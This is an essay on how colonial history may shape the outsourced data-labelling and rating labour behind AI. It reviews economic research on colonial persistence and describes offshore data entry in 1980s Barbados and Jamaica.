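# Colonial legacies in the outsourced labour behind AI, and their part in present inequality

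## The work behind AI and what colonial economies left in place

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems learn largely from examples that people have prepared. People draw boxes around pedestrians in street footage, type out recorded speech, or choose the better of two chatbot answers. This is called data work, which means preparing, labelling, checking or rating the data and outputs of AI systems. AI companies seldom employ data workers themselves. They buy the work from other firms, and much of it is done in India, Kenya, the Philippines, Madagascar, Venezuela and other countries that European powers or the United States once ruled.

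People disagree about how much that history matters. Cunyan Ma, a Brown University student who mapped the industry, calls the arrangement "AI colonialism", meaning the extraction of difficult, low-paid labour from poorer countries for profit in the West (Brown University, *Brown student maps the hidden global labor powering AI*, 2026). In *Where does AI come from?*, Tubaro, Casilli and colleagues (2025) instead stress how closely data work resembles the older outsourcing of electronics and textiles, though they also found French companies looking for workers in countries with old ties to France. Both descriptions can be right, since colonial rule may be one reason why ordinary outsourcing goes to the countries it does.

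Content moderation, which means checking posts, images and videos against a platform's rules, is part of the same trade. Moderators' decisions often become training material for software that filters posts automatically. Du and Okolo (2025) observe in *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South* that some workers look at toxic material to train the systems that will hide it from everyone else.

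AI's full supply chain also includes mines and electronics factories. *Data from the South, AI in the North*, by the Nairobi research centre CIPIT, lists natural resources and infrastructure among AI's inputs alongside labour. The subject here is the work people do at screens.

### From the buyer to the worker and back

There is nearly always an intermediary between the worker and the buyer, the company whose product uses the work. In *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, a review of public sources for the research organisation SOMO, Silva finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together use at least 30 intermediaries. The true number is probably higher, because buyers rarely disclose which ones they use.

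Some intermediaries are business process outsourcing (BPO) firms, contractors that do office tasks, such as customer calls or data labelling, for other companies, often in other countries. These firms hire, manage and pay the workers. Others are labour platforms, websites that hand out tasks to individuals, whom they usually treat as self-employed and pay per task.

ThePrint's *AI is creating lakhs of low-paying jobs in Gurugram, Noida* describes a 23-year-old annotator in Noida, near Delhi, working on a drone-recognition model for Qatar. The buyer wants software that can recognise a drone from any angle, so it pays a contractor to label footage. The annotator plays a video, finds the drone, draws a box around it, attaches a label and opens the next video, hundreds of times in an eight-hour day. At firms of this kind, team leaders and quality auditors check the output. The buyer then trains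 its model on most of the labelled frames and keeps the rest to test whether the model can detect drones in images not used in training.

The buyer pays the contractor, and the contractor pays the workers a wage. Annotators at Anolytics, one of the Noida companies, told ThePrint that they earn 10,000 to 15,000 rupees a month. Their pay does not depend on whether the client approves each box, but they must hand their phones to a guard at the gate, and the team leader times their 30-minute lunch break. A sister company said the phone rule protects clients' confidential data. *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), a study for the German development agency GIZ, reports that contracts in BPO firms are mostly short. The images can also be disturbing. Kenyan labeller Ephantus Kanyugi told AFP (2025) about zooming in on the wounds of dead people to outline them.

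A developer can instead have chatbot answers rated through an online platform. It has its chatbot write two answers to the same question and posts the pair as a task. A worker who has opened an account, and perhaps passed a test on sample tasks, reads both and marks the better one. According to Oxford Economics' *The Economic Impact of the Data Annotation Industry* (2025), raters consider tone, ethical norms and possible harm as well as accuracy. The developer uses many such choices to train a second model, which predicts the answer people would prefer. The developer then adjusts the chatbot towards answers that the second model scores highly. Engineers call this method reinforcement learning from human feedback.

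When people work through a platform, the client checks the quality of what they submit. If the client approves it, the platform takes a fee from the worker, the client or both and transfers the earnings, according to the World Bank's *Can Poor, Vulnerable, and Low-Skilled Workers Also Access Digital Jobs?* Silva notes that the worker gets nothing for rejected work.

The chain can be much longer than three links. Tubaro and colleagues interviewed a French worker who checked whether a voice assistant had understood its users. The American buyer used a Chinese platform, which advertised the job on a Japanese website and left recruitment to a Spanish subcontractor. An Italian firm managed the daily work.

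The two routes also overlap. Silva classes Appen, a large supplier of data work, as a BPO firm, while GIZ lists it among the platforms. Both classifications are reasonable, because Appen started as a self-service marketplace and now also trains and supervises teams for particular projects. Newer mixtures include Uber, which began offering labelling tasks to its drivers in 12 Indian cities in September 2025.

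Whether work goes to a platform or a BPO firm depends mostly on the task. Tubaro and colleagues found that preparing data, where volume counts more than precision, goes to platforms more often than other tasks do. Firms tend to get the work of standing in for software that does not work well enough, and of checking systems already in use, which requires accuracy and discretion. A BPO firm needs offices, managers and a supply of educated people who speak the client's language, all in one city, whereas a platform needs little more than an internet connection and a way to pay. One would therefore expect colonial history to leave a clearer mark on BPO work.

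The buyer has more bargaining power than the intermediary. According to Silva's figures, a single client can account for 14 to 48 per cent of a supplier's revenue. Google accounted for roughly 30 per cent of Appen's revenue when it ended their contract in 2024. A year earlier, American workers training Google's model had won a rise from $10 to $14.50 an hour.

### How many people do this work, and where

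Nobody has a reliable count of the world's data workers, and the largest figures in circulation include other online workers. The World Bank's *Working Without Borders* put the number of people doing any kind of online gig work at between 154 million and 435 million. The low figure comes from scraping platforms and measuring website traffic, and excludes China. The high figure comes from an online survey in 17 countries, which the researchers extrapolated to the rest of the world. Du and Okolo mistakenly give this range as the number of "data laborers", although it includes freelancers of every sort.

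A later World Bank note counts only "microworkers", people who complete small online tasks, and puts their number at 156.4 million, or 35.9 per cent of the high figure. This category is still far too broad, because it includes filling in surveys, liking posts for advertisers and solving captchas, the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. Most microworkers also spend fewer than ten hours a week on these tasks.

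Registered accounts are a poor guide as well. Kässi, Lehdonvirta and Stephany (2021), in *How Many Online Workers are there in the World?*, estimated that online labour platforms had 163 million registered profiles, of which about 19 million had ever obtained work. Only 5 million, about 3 per cent, had obtained a substantial amount, meaning ten completed projects or $1,000 in earnings. Many of those profiles presumably belonged to designers or programmers.

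All these estimates cover only platforms, so they miss people employed by BPO firms. Official statistics tend to miss them too. India's labour force survey uses a 2015 list of occupations that includes data entry clerks but has no explicit category for AI data work, as The Wire's *India's Data Workers* points out. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025) identified 17 firms doing AI data work on the continent, and noted that people who label data and moderate content may have contracts as "customer service representatives", which can hide the work they do.

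National counts are smaller and more believable, though each has its own gaps:

| Place | People | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | nearly 200,000 | Anyone who earned from data annotation, adjusted for people on several platforms (Oxford Economics) |
| China, 2026 | about 140,000 | Employment in seven pilot cities only |
| India, 2024 | about 70,000 | 50,000 freelancers and 20,000 full-time annotators, a press estimate (The Wire) |

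The Chinese figure comes from Xinhua's *China builds around 120,000 high-quality datasets* (2026). Scale AI, which sells data annotation, commissioned the American figure. India's software industry association, which has an interest in the business, expects the country's workforce to reach up to a million by 2030, including part-timers.

The three rows add up to roughly 410,000 people, but they leave out most of China and all of Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia. A world total in the low millions for people who do data work regularly seems plausible, but it is a guess. The figure of "hundreds of millions" is not a count of data workers.

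The table also gives a lopsided picture of where they are, because it shows only places where someone has counted them. On one large microwork platform that the World Bank studied, the share of workers from low- and middle-income countries rose from half in 2009 to 84 per cent in 2023. South Asia drove much of the growth, and few of the platform's workers came from sub-Saharan Africa. GIZ names India, Pakistan, Bangladesh, the Philippines, Indonesia, Vietnam and Malaysia as centres of this work. In Africa it lists Kenya, Ghana, Nigeria and South Africa, and in Latin America Venezuela and Argentina. How people get the work varies within continents. Outsourcing firms are prominent in Nairobi, while most data workers in Egypt go through global platforms, according to *Data Work in Egypt* (2026).

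Every country on GIZ's list was once a colony or part of one, but so were most countries outside Europe. The pattern is therefore only weak evidence that colonial rule helped put these countries on the list. Finding out whether it did requires knowing what colonial rule left in them.

### Five common legacies

A colonial legacy is a present condition, such as a language, a law, a trade route or a distribution of schooling, that colonial rule helped to cause. Colonies differed greatly, but five features recur.

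The first is production for export to the ruling country. In Mozambique, Portuguese officials forced peasants to grow cotton, which licensed companies bought at low fixed prices and shipped to mills in Portugal. Such an economy had merchants, credit and shipping for trade with the ruling country, but much less for trade with its neighbours.

Many colonies also acquired an official language that few people mastered. France ruled Madagascar until 1960, and French is still an official language there. Tubaro and colleagues put the share of the population who speak it at only 26 per cent, whereas nearly everyone speaks Malagasy. Jobs with foreign clients that require fluent French are therefore open only to a minority, mostly those who stayed longest at school.

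Schooling often stopped at what the colonial administration needed. Missionaries in the Belgian Congo taught large numbers of children to read, and a much smaller group went on to train as clerks and medical assistants. Almost nobody went further, and the country had a few dozen university graduates at most when it became independent in 1960. The numbers were less extreme in other colonies, but schooling there also commonly aimed to produce subordinate office staff.

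Colonial labour law supplied employers with workers. In Southern Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, the Masters and Servants Ordinance of 1901 made it a crime for an African worker to disobey an order or leave a job before the contract ended. Taxes payable in cash pushed people into these contracts.

Finally, transport and cable lines led to the ports. In the Gold Coast, now Ghana, the British built a railway from the harbour at Sekondi to the gold mines at Tarkwa and on to Kumasi. Undersea telegraph cables joined colonial ports to London, so a message could reach Britain more easily than it could reach an inland town. Not all of this was specific to colonial rule, since an inland mine needs a line to the sea under any government. Historians and economists have used statistics to try to find out whether such arrangements still affect incomes today.

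### Three kinds of colony

Countries inherited more or fewer of these features depending partly on what their colonial rulers wanted from them. In settler colonies, such as Australia and Canada, Europeans arrived in large numbers, took the land from its inhabitants and set up schools, courts and parliaments for themselves. Where settlers remained a minority, as in Algeria and Southern Rhodesia, these institutions served them and excluded most other people.

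Plantation colonies existed to grow a crop, usually sugar. In Barbados and Jamaica, British planters forced enslaved Africans, whose descendants came to form most of the population, to work their estates. These descendants speak English or an English-based creole, so they hardly face the same language barrier as people in Madagascar. Land ownership divided these societies more sharply than language did.

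Elsewhere a few European officials governed through local chiefs, a system the British called indirect rule. In northern Nigeria the emirs kept collecting taxes and judging disputes under British supervision. The colonial government also restricted Christian missions in Muslim areas. Missions ran most of the schools, so far fewer northerners than southerners learned English.

Many places combined these arrangements. Kenya had white farmers in the highlands and government chiefs across most of the rest of the country. The United States, home to most of the intermediaries on Silva's list, grew out of British colonies with settler farms in the north and slave plantations in the south. In 1898 it took over the Philippines as a colony.

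## How historians and economists trace present inequality to colonial rule

Colonial rule left many countries with few graduates, harsh labour laws and railways that led to the coast. Two groups have studied how much of today's inequality this explains. Between about 1950 and the 1970s, economists, historians and politicians, many of them from former colonies, argued that poor countries stay poor because of their economic ties to rich ones. Words such as "extraction" and "periphery", now common in writing about AI labour, come largely from this group. Since about 2000, economists have produced persistence studies, which test statistically whether a past institution still affects outcomes today.

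### Trade and dependency

Around 1950, Raúl Prebisch, an Argentine economist at the United Nations, argued that the terms of trade kept worsening for countries that sold raw materials. A country's terms of trade are the price of its exports divided by the price of its imports. If coffee becomes 10 per cent cheaper and tractor prices stay the same, a coffee exporter has to ship 11 per cent more coffee for each tractor. In his account, unions and large firms in industrial countries turned technical progress into higher wages and profits. Wages stayed low on plantations and in mines, where many people competed for each job, and better methods mostly made the product cheaper for foreign buyers.

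Prebisch argued that raw materials lose value relative to manufactured goods over time. David Harvey and colleagues tested this in 2010 with prices for 25 commodities, some going back to 1650. Over the long run, eleven had become cheaper relative to manufactures and none had become more expensive. This is decent support for Prebisch, but it doesn't establish a general law of trade. The reasoning about wages could also apply to data labelling wherever contractors can easily replace workers, but there is no long series of prices for labelled images with which to run a similar test.

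Andre Gunder Frank, a German-born economist who worked in Chile in the 1960s, described a chain in which a landowner took part of what peasants produced, a merchant in the provincial town took part of the landowner's gains, and so on through the capital to firms abroad. He argued that this chain had made the people at the bottom poor, and he called their condition underdevelopment to distinguish it from that of a country that had not begun to grow. He predicted that Latin American industry would be found to have grown fastest when war or depression cut the region off from Europe and the United States, and that the regions that once exported most would now be the poorest. The old sugar country of north-east Brazil fits the second prediction. South Korea and Taiwan, both former Japanese colonies, do not fit his account, because they grew rich from the 1960s while selling much of their output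 to the United States and Japan.

The Guyanese historian Walter Rodney applied similar reasoning to Africa in *How Europe Underdeveloped Africa* (1972). The slave trade took millions of mostly young people from the continent. Colonial companies then sent their profits abroad, paid Africans far less than Europeans for the same work and built little industry, while the schools trained junior clerks. Evidence that Africa would have been just as poor without Europeans would count against Rodney, but nobody can observe this directly, and the closest available evidence is mixed. Nathan Nunn found in 2008 that African countries from which traders took more slaves have lower incomes today. But Ethiopia, which Italy occupied for only about five years, was among the poorest countries in the world in the 1990s.

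In *Neo-Colonialism* (1965), Kwame Nkrumah, Ghana's first president, tried to explain why independence had changed so little. He argued that a state could have its own flag and parliament while foreign banks, mining companies and aid donors decided its economic policy, because they could withhold loans or close mines. Botswana is evidence against this, since it overruled De Beers in 1975, raising its share in their jointly owned diamond company to half, and still prospered. Nkrumah might have answered that Botswana went on selling its diamonds through De Beers.

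Immanuel Wallerstein, an American sociologist, thought it a mistake to study countries one at a time. From 1974 he described a single world economy, dating from about 1500, with a division of labour between regions. Firms in the core make things that few others can make, and strong states protect their profits. The periphery makes things that many can make, so competition keeps profits and wages down. A semi-periphery has some of both. Wallerstein held that a country can rise, but that most cannot do so at once, because profits in the core depend on having few competitors. This makes the theory hard to refute, since it fits both South Korea's success and Ethiopia's poverty. A lasting spread of high-profit industries across most of the world would count against it, but the arrival of low-paid work in a new country would not.

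The AI supply chain roughly matches the structure Wallerstein described, with a few large buyers and a great many people who could label their images. This does not establish that colonial rule produced that structure, because any industry with few buyers and many possible sellers would look similar, including one that developed among countries with no colonial past.

### Settler deaths and present incomes

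Countries with secure property rights and restrained governments tend to be richer, but rich countries can also afford better government. This made it hard for economists to measure the effect of colonial institutions. In 2001, in *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development*, Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson tried to solve this problem by looking for an instrument, a variable that had shaped institutions in the colonies but had no other effect on incomes today. They chose the death rate among European soldiers, sailors and bishops, mostly in the nineteenth century.

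Their historical argument is that Europeans settled where they could survive, and demanded the courts and elected assemblies they knew from home. Few settled where malaria and yellow fever killed them, and there the colonial power set up a state to transfer wealth abroad, as in the Congo. Europeans knew which places were deadly. A British committee, for example, rejected an island in the Gambia river as too unhealthy even for convicts, who went to Australia instead. At independence, they argue, new rulers often found an extractive state more useful to keep than to reform, as when Mobutu brought back forced labour in Zaire.

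The statistical work needs two equations. One relates institutions to income:

log yᵢ = μ + αRᵢ + Xᵢ′γ + εᵢ

Here yᵢ is income per person in country i in 1995, and Rᵢ is a score from 0 to 10 for how safe investors' property is from government seizure. Xᵢ covers other influences such as latitude, γ is their effects, μ is a constant and εᵢ is everything left out. The main coefficient, α, is the change in the logarithm of income that goes with one more point on the score. Estimating this equation directly for 64 former colonies gives an α of 0.52, but some of that may reflect the effect of income on institutions.

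The other equation relates institutions to settler deaths:

Rᵢ = ζ + β log Mᵢ + Xᵢ′δ + νᵢ

Mᵢ is the number of deaths a year per 1,000 Europeans, and ζ, δ and νᵢ correspond to μ, γ and εᵢ. Acemoglu and colleagues estimated β at −0.61, so colonies that were deadlier for Europeans have worse scores today. Death rates alone account for 27 per cent of the variation in the scores. The economists then replaced each country's actual score in the income equation with the score predicted by its death rate. The resulting estimate of α, which uses only the part of institutional quality associated with old death rates, is 0.94, with a standard error of 0.16.

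Nigeria and Chile illustrate the size of the effect. Chile's score was about 2.2 points higher than Nigeria's. Multiplying that gap by 0.94 gives a difference of about 2.07 in log income, so Chile's predicted income is roughly eight times Nigeria's. The actual ratio was about twelve. Acemoglu and colleagues regard their figure as an upper bound, because part of the gap in the scores may be measurement error. In the earlier working paper, they attributed about three-quarters of income differences among former colonies to institutions.

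The argument depends on the exclusion restriction, the assumption that settler deaths have no effect on present income except through institutions. This assumption would fail if the diseases that killed Europeans still make Africans and Asians poor. Acemoglu and colleagues answered that adults who had grown up with malaria and yellow fever had considerable immunity. Among soldiers in the British army in Bengal and Madras, 11 to 13 per 1,000 Indians died each year, compared with 70 to 170 per 1,000 British soldiers. When they added present-day malaria to their equations, α, the estimated effect of institutions on income, fell to 0.69 but remained clearly above zero.

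Edward Glaeser and colleagues pointed out in 2004 that settlers also brought their own education and set up schools, so settler death rates might reflect schooling as well as property rights. Both explanations trace national income to colonial rule, so the distinction matters less there than it does for data work, where employers hire people for what they can read and write.

The results are also weakest for Africa. The effect of institutions was no longer statistically significant when the sample included only African countries. One reason may be that settlers there did not behave as the theory expects. Erik Green notes in *European Settler Agriculture and Exploitation of Local Labour in Colonial Africa* (2019) that scholars, including Acemoglu and Robinson in later work, commonly find more extractive institutions in African settler colonies than in colonies without settlers. European farmers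 needed cheap workers and could also get government help. Acemoglu and colleagues themselves mention that the British propped up cereal prices for white farmers in Kenya and held down the cocoa price for African farmers in Ghana.

The economist David Albouy challenged the death rates in a critique also called *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development*. He pointed out that 36 of the 64 countries have a rate borrowed from another country, usually on poor evidence. In the original data, for example, Mexico, Peru, Brazil, Uruguay and four other Latin American countries all have a rate of 71. Albouy also objected to combining death rates for labourers, bishops and soldiers on campaign, whose risks differed greatly. After he corrected for these problems, the link between deaths and institutions no longer held reliably.

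Acemoglu and colleagues replied in 2012 that Albouy was discarding more than half the sample, and that the link held even in the remaining data once the influence of a few extreme death rates was limited. Random errors in the death rates would only blur the result, but Albouy's charge was that the choices behind the data favoured the hypothesis, which can create a result that isn't there. It seems fair to accept the broad contrast between places like Canada and places like the Congo, but to put little weight on the exact figure of 0.94.

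### Forced labour and plantations

Comparing places within one country avoids some of these problems, because the places share a government and a national history. Dell (2010), in *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita*, studied a labour draft that Spain ran from 1573 to 1812. More than 200 indigenous communities inside a set boundary had to send a seventh of their men to the silver mines at Potosí or the mercury mines at Huancavelica, while communities outside it were exempt.

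Dell compared districts on either side of this line, a method called regression discontinuity. If nothing else changes abruptly at the line, a jump in living standards there must come from the draft. She used only a stretch of the southern Andes where both sides lie at about 4,100 metres, and where Spanish officials had assessed both sides for almost the same tax just before the draft began. Households on the draft side consumed about 25 per cent less in 2001, and the share of children with stunted growth was about 6 percentage points higher there. The result for children is firmer, since it comes from a school census of more than 100,000 children near the line. The consumption survey covered only about 1,000 households near the line, and in Dell's most flexible model she could not rule out that the difference was due to chance.

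Dell presents her explanation as a hypothesis. Spain kept large estates out of the draft area so that they would not compete for workers. Elsewhere, landowners with secure titles and political connections lobbied for roads, which small farmers still use to reach markets. Her data do show fewer estates, less schooling in the past and poorer road connections on the draft side.

Abad and Maurer (2025), in *The long shadow of history*, reached a different conclusion using records for 500 indigenous settlements across Peru. They found that forced labour did great damage at first, but that the difference between settlements that sent workers and those that did not had almost disappeared before colonial rule ended. They found no significant differences in literacy, access to land, road density or night-time lighting in later centuries. People had moved away to escape the draft, and new Spanish settlers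 had offered wages to attract them. In *The arm of history is long, but not always strong*, Abad and Maurer also dispute the boundary between the two groups of settlements. They argue that provincial borders shifted with the people who lived in them, so the two groups were mixed together. By their account, Dell read the paper, sent useful comments and disagreed with their interpretation.

A wrongly drawn line would normally make a real effect look smaller, and would not by itself produce a gap of 25 per cent. Agüero and Campanario (2023), in *The Influence of Colonial Institutions during Economic Booms and Distributional Policies*, also found a gap of around 30 per cent in repeated surveys between 2001 and 2019. They used Dell's line, so their work confirms that living standards change there but does not settle whether the draft is the reason. They found no significant income gap among households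 whose head was born in the 1990s. Whatever the gap's origin, cash payments to poor families and pensioners had cut the overall income gap from 34.4 to 28.7 per cent.

Bruhn and Gallego (2012), in *Good, Bad, and Ugly Colonial Activities*, asked instead what colonisers had used each region for. Bruhn gives the main results, for 345 regions in 17 countries of the Americas, in the World Bank's *Did Yesterday's Patterns of Colonial Exploitation Determine Today's Patterns of Poverty?*:

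| Colonial activity | Typical case | Income per person today, compared with regions that had no colonial activity |
|---|---|---|
| "Good" | Small independent farms where few native people lived | About the same |
| "Bad" | Sugar, coffee, rice or cotton on slave plantations | About 30 per cent lower |
| "Ugly" | Estates that exploited a large native population | About 15 per cent lower |

Bruhn and Gallego suggest that the effect works through differences in political representation, and they found no evidence that it works through income inequality. The size of the plantation effect is less certain than it appears in the table. In a 2008 draft by Bruhn and Gallego, which also counted mining as a "bad" activity, the penalty was 13 per cent, and it was statistically significant only when they excluded regions that colonisers had never reached. Sugar also grows only in certain climates. They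 controlled for climate and nearness to the sea, but tropical lowlands may differ from wheat-growing regions in ways that nobody has measured.

Some places that suffered forced labour are now richer than their neighbours. Dell (2021), in *Persistence and transformation in economic development*, describes joint work with Ben Olken on Java, where the Dutch forced people to produce sugar in the nineteenth century. The areas around the old sugar factories are now more industrial and richer than similar areas nearby, with better infrastructure and more education. This does not excuse the coercion, but it means that a history of forced labour is not enough to predict whether a place is poorer than its neighbours. Abad and Maurer argue more broadly that economists have no general theory of which institutions have effects that outlast them.

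### Labour law on paper and in practice

Research on labour law is more directly relevant to the conditions of data workers. The economist Lucas Ronconi collected figures on inspectors, inspections and fines in almost every country for *Enforcement and the Effective Regulation of Labor* (2015). He found that countries with stricter labour codes tend to enforce them less, even after accounting for differences in income. Angola and Venezuela have protective laws and little enforcement, while Canada and New Zealand have the reverse. Countries where more European settlers died have stricter codes today, fewer inspections and larger differences in how the law treats large and small firms.

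In *Colonial history affects labor regulations*, Ronconi argues that extractive colonies developed monopolies and badly treated workforces, which in time led to unrest. Governments passed generous labour laws to buy peace, in Latin America typically about a century after independence and in Africa usually towards the end of colonial rule. But the workers able to organise were in a few profitable firms, so governments enforced the laws there and ignored small workshops. On this account, colonial laws such as the Southern Rhodesian ordinance that made it a crime to quit helped to create the conditions that governments reacted to with protective laws, rather than simply being passed down.

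If Ronconi is right, labour inspectors would probably visit a BPO firm with a thousand employees in one building long before they checked on someone rating chatbot answers at home. However, his statistics rely on the disputed settler death rates, and although his explanation fits those statistics, he has not tested each step of it.

The evidence that poorer countries enforce labour law weakly is stronger than the evidence that colonial rule is the cause. Ronconi and Raphael reviewed the research in *Measuring Effective Labor Regulation in the Less Developed World* (2024) and found that poorer countries have fewer inspections, lower penalties and less trust in the courts than rich ones. They also found that more enforcement brings more compliance. Governments can change enforcement fairly quickly. After Peru set up a national inspection agency in 2013, formal firms faced substantially more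 frequent and heavier fines, according to *Does the Enforcement of Labor Regulations Reduce Informality?* (Pinto, Valdivia Rivera and Winkler, 2026).

### Neighbouring places and missing centuries

Morgan Kelly, an economist in Dublin, argued in 2019 that much persistence research overstates how certain its results are. Neighbouring places resemble each other in soil, religion, wealth and much else. Fifty nearly identical districts therefore provide far less information than fifty unrelated ones, but standard formulas may treat them as fifty separate pieces of evidence. In 27 published studies, Kelly replaced the historical cause with meaningless artificial data that varied smoothly across the map. In most cases, the artificial data explained present outcomes at least as well as the original cause did.

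Economists can correct for this, and Dell did so when she checked that the two sides of her line had been alike. The problem is also smaller in comparisons across a narrow boundary than in comparisons across continents, where one broad difference between, say, West Africa and North America can make almost any historical variable appear to explain a lot. Kelly's test does not prove the historical explanations wrong, because a real cause can also vary smoothly across a map.

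The historian Gareth Austin complained in 2008 that economists were guilty of a "compression of history", linking a cause to an outcome centuries later and skipping what people did in between. In the Gold Coast, African farmers took up cocoa in the late nineteenth century, mostly on their own initiative, and by 1911 the colony was the world's largest cocoa exporter. An analysis that links settler deaths to incomes in 1995 leaves these farmers out.

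Acemoglu and colleagues did include an intermediate stage, measuring limits on rulers' power in 1900. But they had no such data for places that were still colonies then, so they gave all of them, including India, Kenya and the Gold Coast, the lowest possible score. Austin's complaint is stronger for these countries than for Latin America, most of which had been independent for decades. Acemoglu and colleagues do not believe that history fixes a country's fate, and cite Japan after 1868 and South Korea in the 1960s as countries that gained by changing their institutions.

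### From a country's income to one industry

This research makes it likely that colonial institutions lowered incomes in many countries, though the amounts remain in dispute. Low incomes matter for data work because people with few alternatives accept lower pay. But wages are low in many countries, and buyers of data work use only some of them. Averages across dozens of countries are also a poor guide to any one of them. In the data Acemoglu and colleagues used, India scored better than Chile on protection against expropriation, yet its income per person was less than a seventh of Chile's.

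By the same figures, India and Ghana had almost the same income per person in 1995. Britain had ruled both countries and left them English as an official language, but only India became one of the world's main suppliers of software and office services. India's size is part of the reason, but a theory of national income cannot explain the rest. To test whether colonial history affects data work itself, researchers would need to compare countries with similar wages and different colonial histories, but most countries lack the necessary counts of data workers.

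The features of colonial rule that matter for outsourced AI work may also differ from those that matter for national income. Acemoglu and colleagues found that whether Britain, France or another power had ruled a country made little difference to its institutions, once they had taken settler deaths into account. But which power ruled could matter a great deal for a job that requires reading French. French companies' search for workers in countries with old ties to France would then depend on something that hardly appears in research on national income.

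## Barbados and Jamaica: offshore data entry before AI

Barbados was a British sugar colony for more than three hundred years, until 1966. Less than two decades later, companies in the United States were flying paper documents to the island, mostly insurance claims and used airline tickets. Women there typed the contents into computers and sent the data back. This offshore data entry is the closest forerunner of today's data work. In both, a company pays people in a poorer country to convert material that its software cannot read.

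The first offshore data-entry firm in the eastern Caribbean opened in Barbados in the mid-1960s, according to *The Caribbean Basin Initiative* (Dawkins, 1988), a paper for a US State Department seminar. Computers still used punched cards, and cargo ships brought the documents. The industry stayed small until satellites could return the data within hours.

### Why American Airlines went to Barbados

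American Airlines set up a subsidiary in Barbados, Caribbean Data Services, in 1983. Dawkins describes its routine in 1988. Every evening the airline gathered the day's ticket stubs in Miami and flew them to the island. Keyers typed in the details, and a satellite link carried the data to the airline's accountants in Tulsa, Oklahoma, 30 hours after the stubs had arrived. Reservation clerks had already typed much of this information into a computer to print the tickets, so the keyers were partly retyping data to get it from one computer system to another.

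In *Off-Shore Office Work* (1985), the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised the US Congress, reported that one company had been paying American data-entry workers $9.50 an hour and paid about $2.10 in Barbados, 78 per cent less. OTA did not name the company, but the details fit American Airlines. The company's managers had expected the Barbadian workers to reach 70 per cent of the American standard. Within a year, they were outperforming American colleagues who had over five years' more seniority.

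American Airlines also already flew to Barbados. According to Time's *Have Data, Will Travel*, the morning flight that brought holidaymakers also carried about 500 kilograms of documents. Washington's Caribbean Basin Initiative, a package of trade preferences for the region, is unlikely to have been the main attraction. It took effect in January 1984, three months after the company started production, and contained no provisions specific to data processing. Caribbean Data Services had 450 employees by February 1988 and more than a thousand in 1997.

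### Three keystrokes a second

OTA gave the industry's standard speed as 10,000 keystrokes an hour, or nearly three a second. To catch mistakes, firms had two or three people type the same document and used a computer to compare the versions, on the assumption that no two people would make the same error. Three typists' wages for an hour came to $28.50 in the United States and $6.30 in Barbados, so three Barbadians together earned less than one American. Companies that label images for AI use much the same method when they give one picture to several annotators and compare the results.

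The computers also monitored the typists. In *High Tech and High Heels in the Global Economy* (2000), the anthropologist Carla Freeman describes a hundred women on one floor keying more than 300,000 ticket stubs from an airline's 2,000 daily flights, while their terminals recorded their speed and accuracy. On the floor below, a similar number processed medical claims for an American insurer. At American Airlines, managers in Barbados studied figures on the keyers' efficiency that were sent back from the United States.

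*Is Local* (Freeman 2001) describes a firm that typed texts for foreign publishers and based typists' pay on speed and accuracy. A "materials controller" walked the floor all day handing out pages so that no typist lost money by waiting. Tying pay to speed probably raised the risk of strain injuries, according to a study published by the United Nations University, though an irregular supply of work may have given some offshore typists a rest.

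Barbados was not the cheapest place in the region. Bibby (1997), in *Offshore data processing*, quotes these wages from a report for an international trade union body:

| Place | Hourly pay for data entry, mid-1990s (US dollars) |
|---|---|
| United States | 7.00–8.00 |
| Barbados | 2.00–2.88 |
| Grenada | 1.26–2.10 |
| St Lucia | 1.10 |
| Jamaica | 0.80–1.00 |

All four islands are former British colonies where schools teach in English. This helped them compete for the work, but it cannot explain why a data entry worker in Barbados earned at least twice as much as one in Jamaica.

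### An office job

Nearly all the keyers were women, typically between 18 and 35. Most had finished secondary school, and some had studied further. Dawkins thought the work appealed to the former "good student" who did not want a job in a hotel or on a farm.

Critics called such places electronic sweatshops, and Freeman agrees that the work closely resembled an assembly line. But the women spoke of themselves as professionals and did not see themselves as factory workers. They wore skirt suits and high heels to work and sat in air-conditioned rooms. Their mothers and grandmothers had worked in cane fields and other people's kitchens, and many of their sisters and neighbours worked in nearby factories. Freeman calls the jobs "pink-collar" because employers designed them for women and they combined the routine of a factory with the look of an office.

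Keeping up this status was expensive. Companies had dress codes, colleagues judged one another's clothes, and wages were low, so many women earned extra money by sewing, baking or styling hair. Some flew to other islands with empty suitcases and brought back clothes to sell. The largest employer indirectly helped this trade by rewarding its best workers with vouchers for American Airlines flights. Two vouchers were enough for a flight to San Juan, Puerto Rico, and three for a flight to New York. Danielle told Freeman about being both proud of the job and bored by it, and valued the regular pay because "it helps me budget better and plan for things".

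This is good evidence that the women preferred data entry to the other jobs open to them, but weaker evidence that the terms were fair, because the professional image also suited employers. Freeman thinks this image helps explain why these workers stayed outside the unions in a country where unions were strong. Several managers also told Dawkins that they had kept unions out by treating workers with paternal care, and the shrewder ones let supervisors give each woman a paid day off every month without asking why. By 1997 the Barbados Workers' Union had members at most of the large data centres, but it was still struggling to get the companies to recognise it.

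### English, sugar and cables

Freeman credits British colonialism with the educated, English-speaking workforce that drew companies to Barbados. The language did come from colonial rule, but the schooling also owes a good deal to Barbadians, whose elected government abolished fees in public secondary schools in 1962, four years before independence. Most of the women who entered ticket data in the 1980s were young enough to have benefited.

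English also mattered less for entering tickets than for processing insurance claims, which someone has to read and judge. American Airlines opened a second plant in the Dominican Republic, a Spanish-speaking former colony of Spain. Dawkins found 206 people there entering credit card slips, at a third of the labour cost in Barbados. The plant returned its data within 24 hours, whereas similar bulk work in the eastern Caribbean would have taken 72. Some companies told OTA that they had excellent results even when typists could not understand the text, because typists only have to recognise each character.

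The plantation economy left poorer women with few kinds of paid work, so many applied for data entry jobs. Most worked on the sugar estates or in domestic service, and later also in factories. Companies in Barbados and Jamaica told OTA that they always had more applicants than jobs. Part of the job shortage in Barbados came from the island's small size, and would have existed even without a colonial past. Barbados has roughly a quarter of a million people, and the British High Commissioner told Dawkins that islands this small could not support factories by selling to their own inhabitants.

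The telephone company had the most direct imperial origins. British firms extended the empire's telegraph network through the Caribbean from about 1870. Governments in London wanted routes that avoided foreign territory, so that no other power could read or cut off their messages. Cheap radio threatened to ruin the cable companies in the 1920s, so Britain backed their merger with Marconi's radio business in 1929. The combined company became Cable and Wireless in 1934. The government nationalised it in 1947 and began selling it to private investors in 1981.

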